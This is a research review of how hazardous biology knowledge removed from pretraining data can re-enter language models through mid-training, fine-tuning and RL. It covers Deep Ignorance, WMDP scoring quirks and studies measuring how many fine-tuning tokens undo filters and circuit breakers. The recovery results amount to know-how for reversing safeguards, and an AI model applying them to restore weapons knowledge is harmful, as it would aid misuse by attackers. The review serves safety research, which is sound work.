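# Reintroduction of filtered hazardous knowledge in mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data

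## The stages of training and where hazard filters are applied

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. They then adjust it further so that it answers questions, writes code or operates other software as people want. The training text includes public papers and web pages relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and a model that learns from them can repeat and combine what they contain. Some developers therefore run a hazard filter before training, a procedure that finds and removes text containing knowledge useful for serious harm.

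The obvious place to apply a hazard filter is pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage. But later stages train the model on other data before release, and that data may reintroduce the knowledge that the filter removed. Whether it does depends on what data each stage uses and how the filter selects text to remove. The test scores that researchers use as evidence also need careful interpretation.

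### One model from start to finish

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives the size of every training stage for one model. The model has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of which are active for any one piece of text.

Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The data are plain documents: about 55% code, 21% science and mathematics, and the rest mostly web pages, PDFs, books and journals. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely.

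Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, keeps the pretraining task but changes the data mix. Microsoft AI's mid-training ran for 3.55 trillion tokens, a little under an eighth of the pretraining total, with 55% code, 35% science and mathematics and 10% everything else. Microsoft AI kept academic PDFs with structured reasoning and dropped those that merely state facts. The stage has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training that blends specialised data with general text, and says it is usually smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training.

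Whether a filter on the pretraining corpus also covers mid-training depends on where the mid-training text comes from. Microsoft AI drew all of its mid-training text from the pretraining corpus, so a single filter would cover both stages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models on 500 billion tokens and then on a 50-billion-token mid-training mix of fresh material. Half of the mix was web pages that the models had not yet seen, and most of the rest was academic papers, encyclopedia articles and collections of worked tasks. A filter on the pretraining corpus alone would not check any of the text in such a mix.

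Fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts and answers so that it learns to produce similar answers. These datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than a pretraining corpus. Microsoft AI found that about a million reasoning traces (written steps leading to an answer) were enough to transfer the skills of one trained version of its model to another. Much larger sets added little and risked making the model's writing less varied.

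In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes many attempts at each problem, up to 128 in this case, instead of copying a given answer. A scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the better ones more likely. Microsoft AI assembled more than five million science and mathematics problems for this stage, many of them from textbooks and academic PDFs. Mathematics makes up 58.5% of the problems, chemistry 10.9% and biology 1.9%. The company also built 265,617 software tasks, each with a working copy of a code repository and tests to grade the result.

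Fine-tuning usually comes before RL, but Microsoft AI trained three specialist models by RL, merged them into one by fine-tuning, and finished with a short further RL run. Later-stage data therefore varies in kind and in when it enters training. A developer who filters "the fine-tuning data" may have covered anything from a few thousand chat examples to a million traces that another model wrote.

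### How a hazard filter decides

The simplest filter is a keyword list. A program counts how many listed terms a document contains and flags the document if the count reaches a threshold, which O'Brien and colleagues set at two. This takes very little compute but is very crude, since a paper on vaccine safety shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on making a virus more dangerous. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, their list flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but only 44% of its flags were correct.

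Those two figures correspond to two kinds of error, false negatives (hazardous documents that the filter lets through) and false positives (harmless documents that it removes).

A trained classifier, a small language model that has learned from labelled examples, can make finer distinctions than a keyword list. It scores each document for how hazardous the text looks, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe this set-up at the AI company Anthropic, where they tuned the threshold to balance safety against usefulness. A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. O'Brien and colleagues, whose classifier checked only the documents that the keyword list had flagged, removed about 5% of their mid-training documents at a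 threshold of 0.0105 and about 2% at 0.5. Thresholds can't be compared across classifiers (Chen and colleagues settled on 0.939 for theirs), so outsiders learn almost nothing about a filter from its threshold alone.

A classifier's performance also depends on the kind of text it classifies. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model given written instructions. But when they added it as a second check after their small classifier on real pretraining data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar worry because nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite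 many of them as lectures, exams and news-style articles.

A developer can run the classifier used to filter pretraining data on fine-tuning examples or RL problems too. But these consist of short questions, worked solutions and code, so the classifier's error rate on web pages is a poor guide to its error rate on them. In RL, some of what the model reads, such as program output or search results, is also produced only during the run, so a filter applied to stored files doesn't cover it.

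### What WMDP measures

Researchers usually test whether a filter kept out the knowledge it targeted with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions released in March 2024. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 biology questions.

Each question has four options, so random guessing should give an accuracy of about 25%, and only accuracy above that level is meaningful. Chen and colleagues report that their filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. This 2.9-point drop eliminated a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance.

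WMDP is a proxy because its questions cover harmless knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge. Answering them all requires wide reading in virology and neighbouring fields, but not knowing how to build anything. The test does not measure laboratory skill, planning, tool use or the ability to read images. A low score is decent evidence that a model lacks the background knowledge, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could help with an attack.

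The test is also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three large models that saw only the four options, without the question, scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way and kept the other 868. They also used a second version that shows no options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. The same unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% on the reduced set, so scores from different versions of WMDP are not comparable.

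### Three ways a later stage can raise the score

If a filtered model scores 30% after pretraining and 36% at release, the later training data may have supplied missing facts, which is reintroduction in the plain sense. The data may instead have taught the model to make better use of facts it already had, which can happen even if the data contains no hazardous text. Or it may have given the model practice at multiple-choice tests.

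The clearest evidence that further training can improve a model's use of facts it already has comes from a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues. Alongside filtering, they tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text but leaves the underlying facts largely in its parameters. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Harmless training can thus restore suppressed knowledge but not knowledge the model never learned, although no filter is perfect and a filtered model always has some hazardous knowledge.

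Practice with the test format seems to help less, at least for a model that has already seen many tests. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with their keyword list. The filtered model gained 1.96 points on WMDP and the unfiltered one gained 2.07. Both had seen billions of tokens of test-like tasks in mid-training, so a model without that background might gain more. Microsoft AI turned most of its multiple-choice RL problems into open questions but kept a small share so that the model would know the format. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, and scores often went up. False documents should not teach true facts, and they suspect that the biological subject matter helped the models to exploit regularities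 in the test.

A twin of this kind is the best tool for telling the explanations apart. Format practice should raise both models' scores about equally, as it did here. Supplying missing facts should raise the filtered model's score more, since the unfiltered model already has those facts. Better use of existing facts should raise the unfiltered model's score more, since it has more facts to use. A developer who trains only the filtered model cannot make this comparison, so any of the three could explain a rise of a few points. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, makes a rise even harder to interpret. It does supply facts, but exactly the ones on the test, so the score rises by more than the hazard does.

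### An invented calculation

To estimate how much hazardous data a later stage could reintroduce, this example uses the stage sizes from *Deep Ignorance* and invented values for the hazardous shares and the filter's success rate.

A hypothetical pretraining corpus of 500 billion tokens, 0.1% of them hazardous, contains 500 million hazardous tokens. A filter that removes 95% of these leaves 25 million. Suppose the developer then adds an unfiltered mid-training mix of 50 billion tokens, of which 0.5% are hazardous because the mix is rich in scientific papers. This adds 250 million hazardous tokens, ten times what the filter left. Over both stages, the model is trained on 275 million hazardous tokens instead of the 750 million it would have been trained on without any filtering, so a filter that removes 95% of the hazardous tokens in pretraining reduces the total by 63%.

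The estimate depends most on the assumption that mid-training text is five times as hazardous as pretraining text. That multiple may be too high. At the 0.5 threshold, O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents, a ratio of roughly two. At that ratio, the unfiltered mix would add a little over 100 million tokens, still four times the remainder.

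The sum also gives every token equal weight, even though models see some tokens more often than others. In Microsoft AI's pretraining run, the model saw the average mathematics token 5.28 times but saw only about half of the available web text, so a model could see a small hazardous set several times if it were in a favoured source. Tokens differ in quality too. A review article that explains why a technique works will probably teach a model more than the same number of tokens of passing mentions, and mid-training mixes select for that kind of explanatory text. The sum leaves out the order of training as well.

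### Whether a model retains late text better

If training gradually overwrites what a model learned earlier, the model should retain text from the last tenth of the run better than text from the first tenth, and 250 million late tokens would have more effect than the same number of early ones. Decent evidence supports this, with an important exception at the very end of the run.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) is the most direct study. It measured how well finished models, of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, predicted each batch of their own training text, in the order of training. The models predicted early text about as well as text they had never seen, and predicted some later stretch clearly better. In many runs, that stretch ended before training did.

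The reason lies in the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, which developers usually lower as training goes on. Late text has little training after it to overwrite it, but it also moves the parameters less. With AdamW, the standard training algorithm, the final parameters are in effect a weighted average of all the updates, and the update at step $i$ of $T$ carries the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

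where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that step and $\lambda$ is a constant that shrinks the parameters slightly each time. The product favours late steps. The factor $\eta_i$ in front of it counts against them once the learning rate has fallen near zero. Bergsma and colleagues combined this weight with a correction for how far through training the step falls, since early updates also lose value as the rest of the model changes around them, and they could then predict the shape of the curve before training a model.

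Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether the curve is useful. They trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model, placing the same five billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run for each. The copy that received the text at the curve's low point performed best on code. A result from Meta's Llama 3 models is also consistent with the curve. Meta ended training on mathematics problems and saw strong gains in the 8-billion-parameter model but none in the 405-billion one. Bergsma and colleagues worked out that the larger model had taken only about three steps on that data, with a learning rate close to zero. Nobody reran the large model to test this after-the-fact explanation, but it is convincing.

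Liu and colleagues found that, in models of up to one billion parameters, increasing the share of specialised data in the mix could not make up for introducing it late, apparently because the model had become less able to adapt. They measured how well a model adapts to a new domain, not whether it remembers a passage. A model might therefore remember a fact it saw late but use it less well than if it had seen the whole subject from early on. However, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) offers evidence that for some tasks a model does not need to see the relevant data in pretraining at all, provided that the later training is done well, so hazardous data introduced late may still be harmful.

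How well a model retains knowledge from mid-training also depends on the training that follows. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model could correctly use the first fact less than a tenth of the time when each later fact was taught by repeating the same statement, but the first fact stayed far more usable when the later ones were taught through varied examples. Fine-tuning sets are usually varied, which would help knowledge from mid-training survive, though a result from ten later facts may not hold for a million fine-tuning examples.

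The evidence seems fairly firm that a text's position in training affects how well a model retains it, at least for models up to a few billion parameters. It is less certain how this applies to hazard filters. Bergsma and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text on average, which is weak evidence of whether a model can answer questions about rare facts, and none of these experiments used hazardous material or followed it through RL. In the invented mix, each of the 250 million late tokens probably has somewhat more effect than each of the 25 million that the filter missed. The late tokens might have almost no effect if the developer had put them all in the last few steps of the run.

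## Deep Ignorance: filtering both pretraining and mid-training data

*Deep Ignorance* is probably the most thorough public experiment on filtering both pretraining and mid-training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran it with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues released the results in August 2025 and published them at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained each model from scratch through both stages and changed only the filter between runs, so a difference in scores between two models comes from the data or from chance.

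The models have 6.9 billion parameters. One full run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and spent the rest of their budget trying more filters.

The researchers also chose a mid-training mix meant to give the unfiltered model enough hazardous knowledge for filtering to make a visible difference. Academic papers make up 23% of the mix's tokens, and it contains a larger share of science than the mix behind OLMo 2, an openly documented model with a similar recipe. This makes it a harder case for filtering than an ordinary general-purpose mix.

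### From keyword list to classifier

The filter starts from 24,453 biology papers collected for WMDP as examples of hazard-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues set some aside for testing and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, list the specialist terms in 15,231 of them. The same model then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk when taken alone. The researchers also compared the hazard-related papers with ordinary biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazard-related ones. That left 6,178 terms, including many that biologists use routinely, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

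A document with fewer than two of these terms goes into the training data. The strict version of the filter removes all the others, while the looser version passes them to a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazard-related. The classifier reads a long document in pieces, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece's estimated probability of being hazardous is above the threshold. The main threshold is 0.0105, or about 1%.

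Building this two-step filter and running it on both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training a model. Half of that was used to generate rewritten papers for training the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. Running the classifier on the mid-training documents took about 0.025% as much compute as training a model. Compute is therefore unlikely to be the reason if a developer has a filter for pretraining data but doesn't use it on mid-training data.

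However, the choice of papers makes the filter look more effective than it otherwise would. WMDP's creators wrote biology questions from papers in this collection, so the keyword list and the classifier both target material on the test. A developer without papers so closely tied to the test should expect a smaller drop in WMDP scores from removing the same number of documents.

### How much of each stage the keyword list flagged

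The keyword list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The mid-training mix is rich in science, so its rate should be higher, but the difference is surprisingly small.

Part of the explanation is that half of the mid-training tokens are web pages from the same source as the pretraining corpus, and the list presumably flagged about 8.4% of those as well. The other documents average about 365 tokens, compared with 1,220 for the web pages, so they are less likely to contain two listed terms. Many are exercises or translation tasks with no biology in them.

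The flagged documents are also very unevenly distributed across sources. O'Brien and colleagues found that academic papers made up most of the mid-training documents their filters removed. If papers account for nearly everything flagged outside the web pages, the list flagged roughly 6.6 million of the 31 million papers in the mix, or about a fifth. The rate for a single source can therefore differ greatly from the overall rate of 9.36%, and a developer could reasonably filter the papers much more strictly than the rest.

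None of this shows how much of the mix was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues did not label a sample of the real training documents, because labelling enough of them would have taken a lot of work, so the filter's error rate on them is unknown. They do print a few mid-training documents that the looser filter removed after they failed both the keyword count and the classifier's check. These include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, but also a paper on hepatitis B, which is a related subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false positive rate.

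The classifier's results at the less sensitive threshold of 0.5 are better evidence, because that setting removes only documents that look more hazardous than not. At that threshold, the mid-training rate was about double the pretraining rate, so the mid-training mix was probably richer in hazardous text, and by more than the keyword list suggests. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately weighted this mix towards science, so the ratio may not hold for other mid-training mixes.

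### Strict and loose filtering of mid-training data

The study's main comparison is between two filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues removed every pretraining document that the keyword list flagged for both models, but they filtered the mid-training data differently. For the "strong" filter, they again removed every flagged document, which was 9.36% of the mid-training documents. For the "weak" filter, they sent the flagged documents to the classifier and removed only 4.96%. The weak filter kept about 3.9 million documents that the strong one removed, so any real difference between the two models must come from mid-training.

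The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing scores about 25% on all four versions of WMDP.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 questions that models can guess from the options alone | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 questions with each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
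| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Both filters worked. Each removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the 868 questions that are hard to guess, and almost all of the margin on the version that scores each answer separately. The remaining multiple-choice margin may therefore reflect test-taking skill as well as knowledge.

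The two filters perform about equally well. The model with the weak filter scores 0.8 points lower on the 868 questions, which is better here, and 2.3 points higher when each answer is scored separately. The standard error of a score near 35% on 868 questions is about 1.6 points. Deep Ignorance also reports two scores for the strong-filter model on these questions, 34.7% in one table and 35.4% in another, so differences of about a point are not meaningful.

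The strong filter does 1.3 points better than the weak filter on the full WMDP test, but this is not good evidence that it removed more knowledge, because the advantage comes from the guessable questions, where the gap is 7.7 points. The extra biology text in the weak filter's mix may help a model pick out the answer that sounds right, much as the deliberately false documents seemed to.

O'Brien and colleagues call the weak filter their most effective set-up because it lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points, while the strong filter lowered it by 1.7. Their judgement seems right. The weak-filter model also has a higher average than the unfiltered one across the four general tests (57.9% against 56.1%), but nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, on which these models' scores vary widely. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% to 47.1% during mid-training alone.

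Both filters removed the 4.96% of mid-training documents that the classifier scored above its threshold, so comparing the two models can't show that filtering matters little in mid-training. A developer who skipped mid-training filtering would train on those documents too. The filters differ only in how they treat documents scored below the threshold. Keeping those documents did no measurable harm, which is decent evidence that the classifier rarely gives a low score to a document that should be removed.

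The two mixes also differ slightly more than the removal rates suggest. To keep the amount of science steady, O'Brien and colleagues replaced what the weak filter removed with more documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

### What mid-training added to each model

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the two-step filter on the pretraining data, which gives all four combinations of strict and loose filtering. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the unfiltered model, adds scores from the end of pretraining, so readers can see how much each model gained in mid-training. The multiple-choice column covers the 868 questions that are hard to answer by guessing. Its scores differ a little from those in the first table because O'Brien and colleagues scored the models more than once.

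| Filter on pretraining data | Filter on mid-training data | Multiple choice, before and after mid-training | Answers scored separately, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.3 → 43.0 | 36.1 → 36.3 |
| Keywords only | Keywords only (strong filter) | 33.3 → 35.4 | 25.7 → 24.4 |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 33.3 → 34.0 | 25.7 → 26.8 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 33.5 → 35.3 | 24.7 → 25.7 |
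| Keywords and classifier | Keywords only | 33.5 → 36.8 | 24.7 → 25.2 |

The choice between strict and loose filtering in mid-training also hardly mattered in the two extra combinations. The strict mid-training filter gave a slightly lower average over the two tests than the loose one after keyword-only filtering of the pretraining data (29.9% against 30.4%), and a slightly higher average after two-step filtering (31.0% against 30.5%). The difference is most likely noise, since it changes direction between the two cases.

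In the first row, mid-training on the unfiltered mix raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score by 4.7 points, but added only 0.3 points when each answer was scored separately. The four filtered models gained an average of 1.9 points in multiple choice from mixes that lacked the removed documents, so hazardous text probably doesn't explain the whole 4.7-point gain. Practice with multiple-choice questions probably explains part of it, because about a sixth of the mix is Flan, a collection of worked tasks that includes many such questions.

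This gain is modest, even though O'Brien and colleagues designed the mix to raise WMDP scores. It may understate the risk of unfiltered mid-training, because the model had already trained on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, which presumably contained many of the same facts. A model with filtered pretraining would lack those facts and could learn more from the same documents.

### The missing combination

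Measuring that would require a model trained on filtered pretraining data and unfiltered mid-training data. None of the 18 models EleutherAI lists has this combination or the reverse. The gap matters because a developer who filters only the pretraining corpus and then adds new mid-training text ends up with a model of the first kind.

The nearest available model used the 0.5 threshold at both stages, which removed only about 1% of its pretraining documents and 2% of its mid-training documents. It scores 38.0% in multiple choice and 29.4% with answers scored separately. Removing those few documents achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the average of the two scores, which suggests that a small set of documents contains much of the knowledge. The model clearly learned more than the strictly filtered ones. But O'Brien and colleagues loosened the filter at both stages, and EleutherAI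 reports no score for this model before mid-training, so the extra knowledge could have come from either stage.

There is reason to expect that an unfiltered mid-training mix would noticeably affect a filtered model. If the documents that the classifier flags at a threshold of 0.5 are of average length, they make up about a billion tokens of the mix, though some will be false positives. O'Brien and colleagues also raised the learning rate again at the start of mid-training and lowered it to zero by the end, so the model would have seen much of that text while its weight updates were still large. However, their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of WMDP's own biology papers. A partial recovery of the filtered knowledge seems most likely, but that is a guess.

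Another group could find out with fairly little compute. The public collection from O'Brien and colleagues includes checkpoints of the filtered models from the end of pretraining and the original unfiltered mid-training mix. Mid-training is one eleventh of a full run, so the missing experiment would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, or half a day on the original cluster.

Broad claims about the method need some caution until someone runs that experiment. The study supports the claim that filtering both stages produces a model that shows much less of the unwanted knowledge on this test. Casper went further in a University of Oxford announcement, saying that a model trained without the knowledge "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

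### Practice on the test format

A filter that removes biology papers may also remove biology quizzes, so a filtered model could score badly on WMDP for lack of practice. Deep Ignorance tests this in an appendix by fine-tuning the weakly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on about 36 million tokens of screened multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set. Each model gained about two points.

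The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on the 868 questions was 9.7 points before practice on MMLU's training questions and 9.8 points after. The practice did change other scores. LAMBADA scores rose by 9.7 points for the unfiltered model and 7.6 for the filtered one, while MMLU scores fell by two or three points, which is odd after practice on MMLU questions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's low score reflects real ignorance, and the stable gap supports that conclusion.

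In the appendix, the filtered model still had not caught up after training on tens of millions of tokens of question-and-answer data, which suggests that fine-tuning on screened data leaves a filter's effect largely intact. The study did not test a developer's ordinary fine-tuning set, not screened with a keyword list, which might have a different effect.

### How far the results reach

Training stopped at the point where a commercial developer would begin post-training. Apart from the separate fine-tuning tests, the models had no instruction fine-tuning or RL, and EleutherAI warns that they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The study is therefore evidence only about pretraining and mid-training. An RL environment full of chemistry or biology problems could have effects that the study's results would not predict.

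They are also weak models, even for their size. On the full WMDP biology test, where the unfiltered model scores 52.8%, OLMo 2 7B scores 67.3% and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4%. Those models trained on far more data, and a model that learns more overall may also learn more from the hazardous documents that a filter misses. Microsoft AI's mid-training stage was also 71 times as long as this one, so a filter with the same error rate would miss about 71 times as much hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of scale to future work, and O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since called one developer's filtering results "pretty weak".

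EleutherAI lists one model for each combination of filters, so there is no direct measure of how much two runs on the same data would differ. This hardly matters for the eight- or nine-point gap between filtered and unfiltered models, but it is another reason to ignore the small differences among the filtered ones.

The study covers only biology, in English. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025), one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a series of examples in the prompt. Chemical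 weapons knowledge looks more like the biology case. Cyber attack skills may not, because many overlap with ordinary programming, which a filter can't remove without making the model much less useful.

Even within biology, filtering affects only what a model stores in its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering stopped the models from using the abstracts, but they could use them again once O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned them on the biology papers.

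## How much later training undoes a filter

The most direct way to measure how well a filter withstands later training is to train the filtered model on the excluded subject and count the tokens needed to restore the knowledge. Researchers who do this usually have in mind an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on purpose. But if a filtered model recovers after a certain number of tokens, a developer whose later-stage data contains about that many similar tokens could also undo the filter by accident.

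### 305 million tokens of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the papers they had used to build the filter. They trained on the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 150 million of them distinct. The unfiltered model had started eight to twelve points ahead, depending on the filter and the version of WMDP, and the filtered models had still not caught up when the fine-tuning ended. Full recovery would therefore take more than 305 million tokens, but it could take 400 million or several billion.

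O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two safeguards added after training, circuit breaking and a variant that also trains the model against disturbances of its internal activations designed to bring out unwanted answers. Before any fine-tuning, both safeguards kept multiple-choice scores lower than filtering did, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long. In earlier work, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning were usually enough to undo such safeguards, and none of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list ran for more than 3,000 steps.

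O'Brien and colleagues also disturbed the filtered models' activations, tuning the disturbance on just 32 questions. This raised multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did little when the models had to score each answer separately. Because 32 questions can contain only a little virology, they suspect that the models picked up general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Such tricks could also explain part of any rise in multiple-choice scores during fine-tuning.

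In the University of Oxford announcement, Casper extended his claim about filtering to models given "further training attempts". The paper he co-wrote with O'Brien and colleagues is more cautious, describing 10,000 steps as a small amount in absolute terms because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than extra training steps, because creating the WMDP datasets and test cost over $200,000. This is somewhat reassuring about attackers, but less so about developers, who already collect scientific papers in bulk and pay experts to write questions and answers.

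### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to go beyond filtering by using some of the withheld text to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field, and biology as the neighbouring field they wanted the model to keep its knowledge of.

The researchers trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the top fifth of the corpus. For suppression, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical quarter of the removed text.

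Both kinds of step use the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage of $n$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A model that gives each correct token a high probability has a low loss. Leaving out some rescaling by the training algorithm, an ordinary step changes the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on permitted text, and a suppression step changes them to raise the loss on medical text:

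$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{permitted}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla L_{\text{medical}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ controls the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set $c$ to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

They then fine-tuned each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. For comparison, they did the same with three other kinds of model. The first had only the filter. The second had the filter followed by unlearning, which scrambles a finished model's internal representation of medical text. The third had token filtering, which hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. The table shows how much PubMed text each model needed, in millions of tokens.

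| Model size | Filter only | Filter, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the dose by just over 20 at the largest size but by only about 3 at the smallest, even though suppression was stronger at the smallest size. The method therefore seems to improve with scale.

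The first column is more surprising, because just 100,000 tokens of training, about 16 papers of the average length in WMDP's collection, undid a filter that had removed a fifth of the corpus. Most of the quick recovery is probably adaptation to a new kind of document, since a model can't learn much medicine from 16 papers but can learn the headings, abbreviations and phrasing of a PubMed paper. Even the unfiltered model would have learned little of that from educational web pages.

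The results on medical exam questions fit this reading. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models until they had used 0.08% as many tokens as in pretraining, or about 16 million tokens for the 1.03-billion-parameter model. The suppressed model had matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text long before that point, but it still did worse on medical questions than the model with only a filter. However, it no longer did worse than the model with token filtering, so suppression had lost its advantage over the best alternative on these questions.

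Suppression also damages some permitted knowledge. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.44, and adding suppression brought the rise to 0.59. For general questions, the rise went from 0.03 to 0.16. The loss on medical answers rose far more, by 4.09 with suppression and 1.27 without. Token filtering and unlearning raised the biology loss by 1.01 and 1.13, so the damage from suppression looks reasonable by comparison, but a developer can't tell from the loss how many more questions the model would get wrong.

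Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, with the number of suppression steps held constant. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made the knowledge harder to restore than starting at the beginning. At 521 million parameters, starting early gave about 85% as much resistance as starting late and did less harm to other subjects. The advantage of a late start fits the evidence that later training affects a model more. This is a disadvantage for the developer when it comes to mid-training, which happens later still, because medical text in that stage would affect the model after suppression had ended.

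### Restoring viral proteins

Some biological models process DNA or protein sequences instead of sentences. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers often release these models' parameters and rely on data filtering to prevent misuse. Most of the evidence on whether filtering lasts comes from ordinary language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, study the question for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

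The protein models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of entries. In the model with 650 million parameters, the wide filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 and the narrow one by 0.102, so removing 42 times as many entries had only 1.6 times the effect. Loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's.

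The effect of filtering grew with model size because unfiltered models improved more with size on viral proteins than filtered models did. On a second task, predicting how mutations change a protein, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes. The filtered model showed only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins, but almost all of the improvement on other proteins.

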